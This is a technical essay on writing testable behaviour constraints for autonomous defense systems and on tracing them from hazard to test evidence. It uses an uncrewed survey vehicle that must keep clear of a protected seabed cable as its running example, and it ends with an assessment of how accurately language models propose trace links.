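INCOSE makes an exception for "shall not be red" if the writer specifies which shades count as red, because an inspector can then check it. An engineer can likewise turn the prohibition concerning the cable into a bounded, observable condition with a required response. A tester can then use the complete log of one mission to decide whether the vehicle complied on that mission.

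A program needs statistics and analysis to judge whether a system will comply with a constraint on missions that nobody has run. In *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, a report for a DoD test centre, Middleton (2021) counts a requirement as verifiable if analysis, demonstration, examination or testing can show whether it has been met. A program therefore does not have to rely on test runs alone to verify a prohibition.

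### What the robot arm shows about conflicts and loopholes

The robot arm in the Department of Defense guidebook cannot obey both "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool". If the engineers instead list the objects it must avoid, the constraint does not cover unlisted objects, such as a mug that someone leaves on the bench.

The Department of Defense attributes such requirements to systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy. More expertise would help, but these are ordinary faults of logic, and an engineer can fix them on paper. The original prohibition needed an exception for the tool. The list needed to cover the things the arm may touch, because there is one of those and no end of things it should avoid. A better pair might be:

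- While the arm is moving, the arm shall keep at least 50 mm from each object that its sensors detect, except the designated tool.
- While the arm is gripping the designated tool, the arm shall limit its grip force to 20 N.

These cover the mug even though nobody thought of it, but they also make the arm stop for harmless things, such as a scrap of paper. The arm will still hit anything its sensors miss, so the engineers need a separate requirement for how well the sensors detect objects.

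INCOSE advises writers to enumerate sets explicitly. This works when the set is closed, although it seems to be the practice that let the mug through. On a given day, mission staff can list every cable they have been told to protect. INCOSE suggests defining such a list once, in a glossary, and using the defined term in the requirements. If "Protected Cable" means each cable on the protected list of the mission chart, staff can add a cable without changing the requirement.

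That does not protect a cable missing from the chart. The program could reverse the list, as with the arm, and confine the vehicle to areas already checked for cables. But the vehicle could then never be the first to survey an unmapped area, and surveying such areas may be the reason for buying it.

The Department of Defense notes that behaviour that is desirable in some circumstances is often undesirable in others, so complete requirements have to specify the circumstances as well as the actions. When a requirement leaves the circumstances out, people usually use their own judgement. A captain with a flooding engine room might cut across a closed area to reach port and explain it afterwards. An autonomous survey vehicle that is low on charge will enter or avoid the same area depending on what somebody wrote months earlier.

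### Absolute limits and the advice to specify "what"

The Department of Defense recommends that requirements focus on what the system should do rather than how, unless the method is itself a requirement. NASA gives the same advice and suggests asking "Why do you need the requirement?" to find the problem behind a proposed solution.

The advice to specify outcomes rather than methods applies to both positive and negative wording, so it is consistent with Fasano and Silva, who want programs to define what an autonomous system must not do "under any conditions". "Shall not come within 500 m of the cable" specifies an outcome and leaves the designer free to choose how to achieve it. "Shall turn to starboard at 600 m" is positive, but it dictates a method, and a vehicle that turned to port would breach it while keeping the cable safe.

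The Department of Defense wants requirements to leave room for changes and for undocumented failure modes, but Fasano and Silva want constraints that stay the same when the autonomy software changes. A program can get most of both by keeping the constraint's wording fixed and changing only the list of Protected Cables from mission to mission. However, anyone who can edit the list can in effect repeal the constraint, so the list needs as much protection as the requirement.

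The thesis is less helpful on how to word a constraint. One of its examples, "abort criteria triggered by sensor degradation", identifies what a limit is about but doesn't specify a sensor, threshold or deadline.

### The parts of a testable constraint

A constraint that a test team can judge has eight parts. The table's middle column gives each part for the cable rule, and the right-hand column gives a likely consequence of omitting that part.

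| Part | In the cable rule | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The vehicle is under way. | Testers disagree about whether launch and recovery count. |
| Prohibited state | The vehicle is less than 500 m from a Protected Cable. | People read "near the cable" as different distances. |
| Measured quantity | Horizontal distance from the estimated position to the nearest charted point of the cable | A vehicle 490 m away horizontally and 150 m above the seabed is 512 m away in a straight line, so it could pass or fail. |
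| Margin | 0.5% of the distance travelled since the last fix | The vehicle can comply by its own estimate while inside the zone. |
| Time limit | Two hours to obtain a fix | The vehicle can put off the fix indefinitely. |
| Response | Stop surveying and obtain a fix. | The software has no instruction for when its position becomes too uncertain. |
| Assumptions | The error bound holds and the chart is right. | Nobody is responsible for checking either. |
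| Priority | The rule outranks finishing the survey and getting the vehicle home. | A vehicle low on charge may take the shortest way back, across the cable. |

Not every document needs all eight parts. Middleton distinguishes a capability requirement, in which the government describes the outcome it needs, from a performance specification, which binds the contractor. A capability requirement might be to detect 95% of expected threats for ten years, provided that another document defines the threats. The specification has to list the exact threats and their parameters, or the program office cannot hold the contractor to it. By the same reasoning, "survey without endangering protected seabed infrastructure" would be enough for a capability document, and the eight parts belong in the specification.

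Some common phrases can weaken a constraint. INCOSE warns that "to the extent practical" gives a contractor grounds to treat a requirement as optional. "Shall be able to avoid the cable" is nearly as bad, because a vehicle that avoided the cable once in 100 attempts would arguably meet it. Reasons should also be kept out of the requirement. INCOSE puts them in a separate rationale field, where the program should record why the distance is 500 m.

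### Sentence patterns

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) helps writers to include the right parts. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce published it in 2009. It consists of a few sentence patterns, most of which open with a keyword that tells the reader when the requirement applies:

| Pattern | Template | Example for the survey vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | The *system* shall *response*. | The vehicle shall record its estimated position once a second. |
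| State-driven | While *state*, the *system* shall *response*. | While surveying, the vehicle shall keep its sonar self-test running. |
| Event-driven | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response*. | When the distance since the last fix reaches 80 km, the vehicle shall obtain a fix within 2 hours. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response*. | If a fix places the vehicle inside the zone, then the vehicle shall leave the zone within 10 minutes. |
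| Optional feature | Where *feature is included*, the *system* shall *response*. | Where the vehicle has an acoustic modem, the vehicle shall report each entry into the zone. |

Writers can combine the keywords, as in "While submerged, when the sonar fails its self-test, the vehicle shall…". The pattern for unwanted behaviour is especially useful for constraints, because it prompts the writer to consider what happens if the vehicle enters the zone anyway.

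INCOSE gives an example of the confusion that such patterns prevent. In the original requirement, a boiler's control system "will close" a valve until the temperature has fallen to 85 °C, "when it will then reopen it in less than 1 second". A reader cannot tell whether the time limit applies to closing the valve as well as reopening it. The corrected version has two requirements, one to close the valve within a second when the water goes above 85 °C and one to open it within a second when the water falls back to that temperature.

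EARS requirements are still written in English, though, so they can contain vague conditions such as "When near the cable". EARS also provides no way to detect contradictions between well-formed sentences. For that, engineers need a notation with exact rules.

### "Never" and "eventually" in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how a system changes over time. Computer scientists have applied it to programs since Amir Pnueli proposed the idea in 1977. Two operators are enough for the cable:

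- **G** *p* means that *p* is true at every moment from now on.
- **F** *p* means that *p* is true now or at some later moment.

If *T* is the vehicle's true distance from the cable in metres, SC-1 becomes **G** (*T* ≥ 500). Logicians call this a safety property. A single logged reading of 499 m can refute it, because no later behaviour can undo the violation. But if the vehicle runs indefinitely, no log is long enough to confirm it. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm, so "the vehicle never transmits on a Tuesday" is also a safety property.

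"The vehicle eventually obtains a fix", or **F** *fix*, is a liveness property, so no finite run can violate it. A ten-hour log without a fix does not refute it, because the fix might come later. This makes "eventually" worse than "never" for a tester. INCOSE has rules against both "eventually" and "not", and the rule against "eventually" is easier to defend.

Bounds solve both problems. With a deadline, the requirement becomes **F**≤2h *fix*, and two hours without a fix is a definite failure. The deadline in effect turns a liveness property into a safety property. A limit on mission length lets the tester confirm that the system met SC-1 as well as detect a violation, as far as the tracking is accurate, because the complete record of a 60-hour mission either contains a distance below 500 m or does not.

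A program also needs deadlines for useful work, such as completing the survey within 72 hours, because a vehicle can satisfy **G** (*T* ≥ 500) by staying at the pier.

### Checking the wording with FRET

Few program offices have staff who are comfortable writing such formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write restricted English instead. Each sentence has up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic and displays a diagram of when the requirement applies. An engineer might enter:

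*In survey mode, the vehicle shall always satisfy estimated_distance >= 500 + 0.005 \* distance_since_fix.*

"In survey mode" is the scope, "the vehicle" is the component and "always" is the timing. Splitting the sentence this way exposes a mistake in the scope, because the limit lapses whenever the vehicle leaves survey mode, including when it breaks off after 80 km to get a position fix. Its position is most uncertain then, and nothing keeps it away from the cable. Deleting the scope corrects this by making the limit apply in every mode.

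FRET can also check whether any system could meet a whole set of requirements, however its surroundings behave within the stated assumptions. The robot arm's original pair of requirements would fail this check. Conflicts between numbers are harder for a reader to spot. Suppose the survey vehicle could get a position fix only at a dock 800 m from the cable. After 80 km of travel, the rule requires an estimated distance of at least 900 m from the cable, so the vehicle is not allowed to reach the dock it needs. It would have to arrive before it had travelled 60 km, when the required distance reaches 800 m. The check can find this conflict only if the engineers have included the dock's position and the vehicle's motion in the model.

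Such tools fit the Department of Defense's advice to use formal methods where possible and document the assumptions carefully, but engineers cannot use them to determine whether 500 m is the right distance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) say in their template safety arguments for autonomous systems that an engineer who replaces the claim "the system has this property" with "the system meets these requirements" must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. FRET helps a great deal with definition and much less with completeness and validity.

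### The cable rule, rewritten

Let *E* be the vehicle's estimated distance from the cable and *d* the distance it has travelled since its last fix, both in metres. The hazard analysis set the minimum for *E* at 500 + 0.005*d*. After 40 km, the error bound is 200 m, so the minimum is 700 m.

At 80 km the bound reaches 400 m, and the vehicle must stop surveying and obtain a fix. The full rule takes four statements:

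| In words | As a formula |
|---|---|
| While under way, the vehicle shall keep its estimated distance from each Protected Cable at or above 500 m plus 0.5% of the distance travelled since its last fix. | **G** (*E* ≥ 500 + 0.005*d*) |
| While the distance since its last fix is 80 km or more, the vehicle shall keep survey mode off. | **G** (*d* ≥ 80,000 → not *survey*) |
| When the distance since its last fix reaches 80 km, the vehicle shall obtain a fix within 2 hours. | **G** (*d* ≥ 80,000 → **F**≤2h *fix*) |
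| If a fix places the vehicle less than 500 m from a Protected Cable, then the vehicle shall be at least 500 m away within 10 minutes. | **G** (*fix* and *E* < 500 → **F**≤10min *E* ≥ 500) |

The arrow means "if… then". A small change to a formula can change what it permits. If the formula for survey mode ended in **F** (not *survey*), the vehicle could comply by pausing the survey for one second and then resuming it.

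Each number needs a reason. Without the 80 km cut-off, the closed strip would keep widening, to 1.5 km on each side of the cable after 200 km, and the program would be relying on the 0.5% figure over distances that its navigation trials might not have covered. The 10 minutes are based on the vehicle's speed. At 1 m/s, it needs 500 seconds to leave the zone from directly above the cable, and the other 100 seconds allow for turning.

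The vehicle can always obey the distance rule by heading directly away from the cable, because each metre it travels adds a metre to its distance from the cable and only 5 mm to the margin. Running parallel to the cable is harder because the margin grows while the distance stays the same. If a 10 km parallel leg begins 40 km after a fix, the vehicle must stay at least 750 m from the cable throughout, since that is the minimum distance at the end of the leg.

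The rule also helps a test team find the cause of a failure. If the team tracks the vehicle's true position independently, 40 km after a fix, it can compare the true and estimated distances from the cable. In one run, the vehicle estimates its distance as 690 m and is really 640 m away. This run would pass SC-1 because the cable was never at risk, but the planner has failed because it accepted less than 700 m. In another run, the estimate is 710 m and the true distance is 490 m. This run would fail SC-1 even though the planner obeyed its rule. The fault lies with the navigation system, whose error exceeded the 200 m bound.

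The four statements apply equally to hand-written rules and to a learned component, before and after retraining, because none of them mentions how the planner works. This supports Fasano and Silva's case for constraints that remain valid when the software changes.

The error bound is the weakest part of the example. Real navigation specifications often give a statistical error rather than a maximum, and NASA's requirements checklist includes "3 sigma" among its examples of tolerances. If errors follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside three standard deviations. A program that set its margin at three standard deviations would therefore have to decide whether a small, known chance of violating the prohibition was acceptable for this cable. It would also need a rule for a faulty navigation sensor, perhaps that the vehicle must act as if it had already travelled 80 km.

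### Why proportionality resists this treatment

Fasano and Silva want their separate enforcement component to hold rules of engagement, legal restrictions and ethical boundaries as "executable logic". Some legal limits are easy to express this way. A program can represent closed waters as a set of coordinates, a protected site as an entry on a list, and an authorisation as a start and end time.

The law-of-war rule of proportionality is harder to write as a testable constraint. It forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An engineer could not fill in the measured quantity in the table of parts, because civilian harm, which includes deaths, injuries and damage, has no common unit with military advantage. Military advantage also depends on the wider operation, about which the weapon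 may have no data. There is no agreed threshold for "excessive" either. A log of the outcome cannot establish whether the attack was proportionate, because the legal test is what the commander could reasonably expect at the time.

INCOSE's list of vague words to avoid includes "reasonable", "appropriate" and "sufficient", all of which would be normal in a legal text. The legal duty to take "feasible" precautions in an attack looks much like the escape clauses that INCOSE rejects. Engineers remove such words so that two readers cannot disagree about compliance, while lawyers keep them because circumstances vary so much that a fixed number would often be wrong.

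A program could replace proportionality with a measurable rule, such as "the vehicle shall not fire if its sensors detect a civilian within 200 m". This rule is testable and may be a worthwhile extra limit, but it is not equivalent to proportionality. It would forbid some lawful attacks and allow an attack on an unstaffed power station that supplies a hospital. By the criteria of Bloomfield and colleagues, the substitute could be well-defined but would not be valid. Passing every test against it would show very little about whether the vehicle's attacks were lawful.

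A more promising approach is to let a commander weigh the harm against the advantage and to constrain the machine's authority: "The vehicle shall fire only at a target that an authorised commander has approved within the preceding 30 minutes." Testers can check the approval, the identity of the target and the time between approval and firing. In effect, the requirement bans a submerged vehicle that cannot receive messages from firing once any approval given before it dived has expired.

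## Recording the links from risk to constraint to evidence

The rewritten distance rule specifies how far the survey vehicle must stay from the cable, but not why the limit exists, which software must follow it, or which test showed that the software does. Engineers record this information as trace links, each relating two items, such as a hazard and the requirement that controls it. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) describes traceability as the ability to follow a requirement's life both forward and backward. Staff can trace forward from a hazard to find out whether anyone has tested the limit on it, or backward from a rule that reduces the area they can survey to find out what they would risk by dropping it.

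### Seven records and six links

A complete chain for one constraint has seven records. For the cable, they might look like this, with invented identifiers and results:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Mission risk | L-1 and L-4: damage to the cable, or a crisis with another state |
| Hazard | H-1: The vehicle is less than 500 m from the cable. |
| Constraint | SC-1: stay at least 500 m away. R-1, derived from SC-1: keep the estimated distance at or above 500 m plus 0.5% of the distance since the last fix. |
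| Component | Route planner, version 3.2 |
| Test case | T-14: a 10 km leg parallel to the cable, starting 40 km after a fix |
| Result | Pass on version 3.2. The vehicle held an estimated 762 m, and R-1 required 750 m by the end of the leg. |
| Accepted risk | Medium risk of contact with the cable, which the program manager accepted for version 3.2 in this survey area |

Each link from one record to the next is a claim that could be false. The allocation of owners below is reasonable, but a program would adapt it to its own staff.

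| Link | What it asserts | Owner | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission risk to hazard | The hazard can lead to this loss. | Safety lead, with mission staff | Nobody can tell whether the program may relax the limit. |
| Hazard to constraint | Keeping the constraint prevents the hazard or makes it less likely. | Systems engineer | The hazard has no control, or the constraint has no reason. |
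| Constraint to component | This component has to keep the constraint. | Contractor's system architect | Each team assumes that another team's software does it. |
| Component to test case | The test would fail if the component broke the constraint. | Test lead | Nobody has tried to make the component break the rule. |
| Test case to result | The result came from this test on this version. | Test team | A pass on an old version looks like a pass on the current one. |
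| Result to accepted risk | The official knew of this result when accepting the risk. | Official who accepts the risk | The decision rests on evidence that nobody can find. |

The link from component to test case is easy to get wrong. SC-1 concerns the vehicle's true distance from the cable, but T-14 checks only the estimated distance. SC-1 therefore needs a second branch to the navigation system, and from there to a test that compares the estimates with an independent track. It also needs a third branch to the people who load the chart. A program that links SC-1 only to T-14 can fill in every row of the table and still have no evidence about navigation or chart loading, two of the three things that keep the vehicle away from the cable.

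The last link also needs care. According to an older briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), an official's acceptance of a risk holds only for a given system configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. The record for the cable therefore has to name the software version and the survey area. When the contractor delivers version 3.3, the test result and the acceptance will still refer to version 3.2, and staff can use the links to work out which tests to repeat. The briefing assigns acceptance of Low and Medium risks to the program manager, Serious risks to the executive level above, and High risks to the service's acquisition executive.

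### Where programs keep the records

Usually, no single tool holds all seven records. The constraint belongs in a requirements database, which stores each requirement under an identifier with its wording, rationale, status and approval history. A small program may instead use a spreadsheet called a requirements traceability matrix, with a row for each requirement and columns for its source and its tests. Both work well for the middle of the chain, but the hazard often appears only as a number typed in by hand. If the safety team renumbers its hazards, that number will refer to the wrong one, and the database cannot detect the error.

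Hazards have their own log, which MIL-STD-882E calls a hazard tracking system. AcqNotes' *Element 2 Identify and Document Hazards*, a page on a defense acquisition reference site, lists what the log should contain: hazards, the mishaps that could follow, risk assessments, possible and selected mitigations, each hazard's status, verification that the risk has fallen, and risk acceptances. Air Force slides published by NDIA (2014) describe such data as mandatory and the log as the core of the safety process. Both the contractor and the government must have access to the log. A GlobalSpec catalogue entry describes the standard format in which contractors deliver the data.

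The log continues after the vehicle enters service. According to AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk*, the program office maintains it throughout the system's life and needs procedures to make sure that risk staff hear about changes, for example by including them in configuration control.

This is substantial evidence against the broad version of Fasano and Silva's claim. DoD's safety standard already calls for a record that runs from a hazard through its mitigation and verification to a signed acceptance. But the log can meet that description with an entry such as "route planner avoids cable; verified by test", which does not identify R-1, the software version or T-14. An engineer would have to ask whoever wrote the entry for these details.

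Engineers can record components more precisely in a model. The Systems Modeling Language (SysML) is a notation for describing a system's requirements, structure and behaviour in connected diagrams. In a SysML model, the route planner is a single object that can appear in many diagrams, so renaming it changes the name everywhere. The links also have types, so an engineer can record that the planner "satisfies" R-1 and that T-14 "verifies" R-1. *Information model for model driven safety requirements management of complex systems* (2012) explains that, in safety work, engineers can assess the effect of a changed requirement by following the network of requirements, functions and components.

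Basic SysML has no standard way to represent a hazard. *Integrating Safety and Reliability Analysis into MBSE* (model-based systems engineering) reports that the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium that maintains SysML, responded to this gap in 2017 by asking for an extension that could represent hazards, the harm they may cause, and structured arguments about safety.

The result was the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML). OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language* (2026) lists version 1.1, from December 2025, as the current formal standard and version 1.2, from September 2026, as a beta. RAAML supports STPA, fault trees and several other analyses, and connects them to the SysML model of the system. OMG's *Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) Libraries and Profiles* (2021) names RelevantTo, ControllingMeasure and Violates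 among its core relations. For the survey vehicle, an analyst could use ControllingMeasure to link H-1 to its controls, and Violates to link an unsafe command to the constraint it would break.

RAAML could hold the chain from loss to component in one model, which makes it the best technical fit among these tools. But it is only a language, so somebody still has to enter the cable, the hazard and the planner, and the test results and signed acceptances will probably stay in other systems. Software teams may also resist it. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) assumes that many of them, including teams that build AI, are unlikely to adopt SysML tools. It proposes keeping requirements as files beside the code, with a scanner that finds further links wherever a programmer has mentioned a requirement's identifier. Programmers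 might well prefer this, but a mention of "R-1" in a comment doesn't prove that the link is correct.

### Assurance cases and the reasons for a link

A trace link records that two items are related, but usually not why. An assurance case can supply the reason. Bloomfield and colleagues build one from claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect them. For the cable, the top claim might be that the vehicle stays at least 500 m away. Three narrower claims could support it: the planner obeys R-1, the navigation error stays within 0.5%, and the chart shows the cable in the right place.

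The engineers must also justify a side claim that these three claims are enough. They may find that the case also needs a claim about the currents in which staff may launch. An ordinary table of links has no natural place to note a missing claim, because every row already in the table could be correct.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask the engineers to write down reasons for doubt, which they call defeaters. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim. For example, all the navigation trials might have taken place in calm water. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing the vehicle 480 m from the cable. The engineers then answer each doubt or change the claim.

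The Department of Defense guidebook lists clear links between requirements, design and evidence as a benefit of assurance cases, but warns that the cases take time and resources and can become hard to manage for complex systems. A program with 50 constraints would do well to write full arguments for the few that protect against the worst losses and keep simple links for the rest.

### How links get lost between tools

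Links are most at risk when people copy information from one tool to another. *Model Based Risk Analysis with RAAML in IBM Engineering Systems Design Rhapsody* (2021) identifies the separation of risk analysis from system design tools as a current challenge. IBM sells modelling software and has an interest in saying so, but the cable example illustrates the problem. A safety analyst exports the hazards to a spreadsheet, and a requirements engineer copies SC-1 into the database. The contractor then imports it into its own database under a new identifier, and the test team files its reports by test number.

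Suppose the safety analysts later learn that the vehicle needs more room to stop and raise the limit in the hazard log from 500 m to 600 m. The requirements database still has 500 m. The contractor builds to 500 m, T-14 passes, and every link is still in place. To catch this, each link has to record the version of each item it connects. If a link joins version 2 of H-1 to version 1 of SC-1, and H-1 is now at version 3, the software can flag the link for review.

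Some researchers want to avoid copying by generating the safety analysis from the design model. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes a plug-in that translates SysML models into a safety language and produces failure analyses from them. It describes the approach as promising but reports several challenges that hold back wider adoption. People would also still have to make some links themselves, because a program can derive the effects of a sensor failure from a design model, but not the risk that a neighbouring state might mistake the vehicle for a saboteur.

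### What DoD asks of digital models

*DoD Instruction 5000.97 Digital Engineering* (2023) requires programs that began after 21 December 2023 to use digital engineering unless the official in charge grants an exception. The Department of War's information sheet *Engineering of Defense Systems* (January 2026) still cites the instruction and describes a move from documents to digital models as the main way of communicating about a system.

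The instruction requires programs to keep their models under configuration control. The models "should be traceable" from operational capabilities through requirements and design to production, test, training and sustainment. This covers the constraint, the component and the test case, but does not mention hazards or accepted risks. The instruction lists ten types of model, including requirements, functional and threat models, but no hazard model.

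The instruction presents the list as incomplete, so the omission does not prohibit a program from including hazards. It also names system safety among the activities in which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees digital engineering. A program can therefore put H-1 in its model and comply fully. But another program could satisfy the same sentence by tracing every requirement to a capability, such as mapping the seabed, without recording why the vehicle must avoid the cable. That would leave out the most important link for a behaviour constraint, which exists to prevent a loss rather than to provide a capability.

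### What a coverage figure measures

Once a program has links, managers will want to know how complete they are. Suppose the survey vehicle's program has 40 hazards and 50 constraints. If 36 of the hazards (90%) have at least one constraint, and 45 of the constraints (90%) have a passed test, a manager might reasonably conclude that the work is about 90% done.

The share of hazards with a complete chain is lower. Suppose each constraint controls exactly one hazard, and a hazard counts as covered only if all its constraints have passed. The five constraints without a pass could all belong to the same hazard, leaving 35 hazards covered, or to five different hazards, leaving 31. Coverage is therefore between 77.5% and 87.5%, and the two original figures are not enough to narrow that range. Coverage could be lower still if some constraints control several hazards, since a single untested rule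 about position fixes, for example, might affect ten.

The denominator can also mislead, because it counts only the 40 hazards the analysts found. If they missed another ten, the first figure should be 36 out of 50, or 72%. Deleting the four hazards that have no constraint from the list would raise the figure to 100% without making the vehicle any safer. Programs should at least report the figure separately for each severity level, because the four without constraints could be the ones that might kill someone.

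None of these percentages measures whether the links are correct. The Department of Defense's *AI-Augmented Requirements Engineering*, guidance for software teams, recommends a similar measure called traceability coverage, the percentage of requirements that a team has traced to their sources and to later products such as tests and code. The measure helps teams find gaps, but a link to the wrong test raises it as much as a link to the right one.

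Errors also accumulate along a chain. If 95% of links are correct and errors are independent, the probability that all six links in a chain are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so roughly a quarter of the chains that look complete would contain at least one false link.

To estimate the error rate, the program can draw a random sample of links and ask someone who did not create them to read the records at both ends. A sample of 60 with no errors would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the links are wrong. Reading is enough for most links, but the link from component to test case can be checked more directly. Engineers can break the rule in a copy of the software and rerun the test. If they remove the 0.5% margin from the planner, T-14 should fail. If the planner still keeps 762 m away because nothing in the test would bring it closer, T-14 provides little evidence about R-1,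 even if the database links the two.

### Why tracing stops at a learned model

In a hand-written route planner, an engineer can link R-1 to the function that calculates the margin, or even to the line that multiplies the distance by 0.005. A reviewer can read that line and check whether it is right. If a programmer later changes a different function, the link helps show that the margin calculation has not changed.

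A learned planner has no such line. Its behaviour comes from many parameters acting together, and the same parameters may also affect how it saves energy or plans a turn. Engineers can link R-1 to the model file, the training run and the training data, but usually not to a specific part of the model that implements the limit. The link to the data might show that 3,000 training examples contained a cable. This is evidence of what the developers wanted the planner to learn, but it doesn't show whether the planner learned it.

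Retraining makes this worse because it can alter parameters throughout the model. When one function of a conventional planner changes, staff can start by rechecking the constraints linked to that function, but after a learned planner is retrained, they cannot assume that it still meets any of the constraints linked to it.

The program can recover some detail in the tracing by assigning R-1 to another component, such as a short hand-written check that rejects any route too close to the cable. Engineers could then trace R-1 to the check's code line by line. This works because the cable's position is on the chart. If the vehicle had to find cables with a learned sonar classifier, the check would depend on the classifier, and the tracing would again stop at a model file. The Department of Defense guidebook advises programs to define clearly which responsibilities belong to the autonomy software,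 to runtime assurance and to fault management, and the constraint-to-component link is a good place to record this division.

### A close parallel in Marine Corps cybersecurity

*Operationalizing Cyber Survivability Through Requirements Decomposition* (Coen and Benn, 2026) found much the same break between policy and engineering records in cybersecurity. Coen and Benn worked in a unit that tests the cybersecurity of Marine Corps systems. DoD wants such systems to prevent, withstand and recover from cyberattacks, and the Joint Staff has defined ten attributes for this purpose, such as controlling access and recovering capabilities.

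Coen and Benn's unit reviewed the documents of several programs and found the attributes in the high-level capability documents, but little sign that anyone had turned them into requirements for particular systems and components. Nobody had linked the policy, the security controls and the engineering records. Coen and Benn say this gap led to inconsistent implementation, redundant testing and a reduced ability to evaluate survivability. They don't give the number of programs reviewed or measure the harm, so the study is better evidence that the gap exists than of how much harm it does.

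Their remedy is a guidebook that supplies the missing middle of the chain. For each attribute, it offers sample requirements, ways to verify them and things to measure, with links to the standard security controls. Programs then tailor the text. One sample requires a system to be able to drop functions that are not critical to the mission or to safety. The tailored version requires it to do so automatically, in a specified order, within 5 seconds of detecting an overload or a verified attack. Tailoring adds a trigger, a response and a time limit, which SC-1 also lacked before it was rewritten.

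One program tried a draft of the guidebook. It selected seven of the ten attributes and took 90% of its cyber requirements and 82% of its verification methods from the draft, with an average of eight methods for each requirement. These figures show that the staff found the text usable, but not that the requirements were right or that the system became harder to attack. The trial had no comparison program, and Coen and Benn acknowledge that they studied only one program, which was still early in its development.

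The approach should transfer to some behaviour constraints. Many uncrewed vehicles need rules for lost communications, uncertain position and failed sensors, and programs could reuse a library of tested wording and matching tests instead of writing their own. The library would help less with a limit specific to one cable in one location. The Marine Corps guidebook cannot serve as this library because its sample requirements deliberately leave out "constraints and restraints" to keep options open for program managers. That choice is sensible for cybersecurity, but it omits the material that Fasano and Silva want programs to record.

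### Language models that propose links

A program with thousands of unlinked records may want to use a language model to find the links. In a common method, software first retrieves the records that look most similar to a given requirement, and the model then decides whether each record is linked to it. Researchers measure the results by precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of true links that the method finds. F1 combines the two into one figure, which is low if either is low.

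Alturayeif and colleagues tested eight models on public data from aerospace and healthcare. In *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on requirements from a real Japanese system. Nearly two-thirds of the true links in their test involved an image, such as a diagram or a picture of a table.

| Study | Link | Precision | Recall |
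|---|---|---|---|
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Aerospace requirement to design element | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Healthcare use case to test case | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Healthcare use case to interaction diagram | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Alturayeif and colleagues | Healthcare requirement to regulation | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Huang and colleagues | High-level to low-level industrial requirement | 0.338 | 0.287 |

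In the industrial test, the software proposed 145 links, of which 49 were correct, and missed 122 of the 171 true links. Its F1 score was 0.310, compared with 0.114 for an earlier text-only method. The researchers had set the software to keep only links that the model rated at full confidence, which removed 67% of the false links but also 27% of the true ones it had found.

Newer models would probably do better than those in the table. Alturayeif and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old. Huang and colleagues had to use models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, because the industrial requirements could not leave the company. Some defense programs will face similar restrictions, although DoD's guidance for software teams also allows cloud services approved for the relevant classification level.

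Even with a more capable model, the prompt has to define what counts as a link. In one of Alturayeif and colleagues' examples, a requirement called for software to place data in a ring buffer, a type of temporary store, and a design note explained how a ring buffer works. The model linked the two, although the dataset records no link between them. Asking whether the design "directly" fulfils the requirement raised one model's precision from 0.38 to 0.49 without lowering recall. The same word appears to have made another model reject nearly every pair.

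Consistent wording may make the task harder. *TVR* (2025), a study of automotive requirements, found that methods based on shared words were ineffective because the requirements followed loose templates and differed only in small details. Constraints written in EARS or FRET would also look alike. For example, "Shall keep at least 500 m from each Protected Cable" and "shall keep at least 500 m from each Protected Wreck" differ by one word but control different hazards.

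*Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* (2026) reports that its method did worst on links from requirements to tests, which a program needs for its evidence, with an F1 of 0.706. Overall recall was 0.687, which the paper argues meets the completeness expected under automotive safety standards. That claim is hard to accept, because at that recall the method would miss about 16 of 50 true links.

The survey vehicle's 40 hazards and 50 constraints make 2,000 possible pairs, of which perhaps 50 are true links. At the aerospace figures of 0.82 recall and 0.40 precision, a model would propose about 103 links, 41 of them true. Staff could review those in a day or two, which is much less work than reading all 2,000 pairs, but nine true links would remain among the roughly 1,900 pairs the model did not propose. The aerospace figures come from a different kind of link, so they are only a rough guide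 to hazards and constraints.

The program might not learn that it had missed nine. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports no recall for its tracing experiment because nobody had a complete set of true links to compare with. A program that turns to a model because its links are missing also lacks a complete set, but it can create a smaller test set by having experts link part of the system by hand.

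*Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025) states that missing a true link is usually worse than proposing a false one, which is right as long as reviewers catch the false ones. For hazards, an undetected false link can be worse because it hides the lack of a control. If a reviewer accepts a link between H-1 and an irrelevant constraint, the hazard appears to be under control and nobody will investigate. If the model misses the link between H-1 and SC-1, somebody will investigate because the hazard appears to have no control.

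DoD's guidance requires people to validate what the model produces. It also suggests that changing 20% to 40% of AI-generated requirements is a sign of healthy collaboration with the tool. That range is not a suitable target for reviewing links, because at a precision of 0.40 careful reviewers would reject 60% of the proposed links, and a reviewer who rejected only 30% would accept many false ones.

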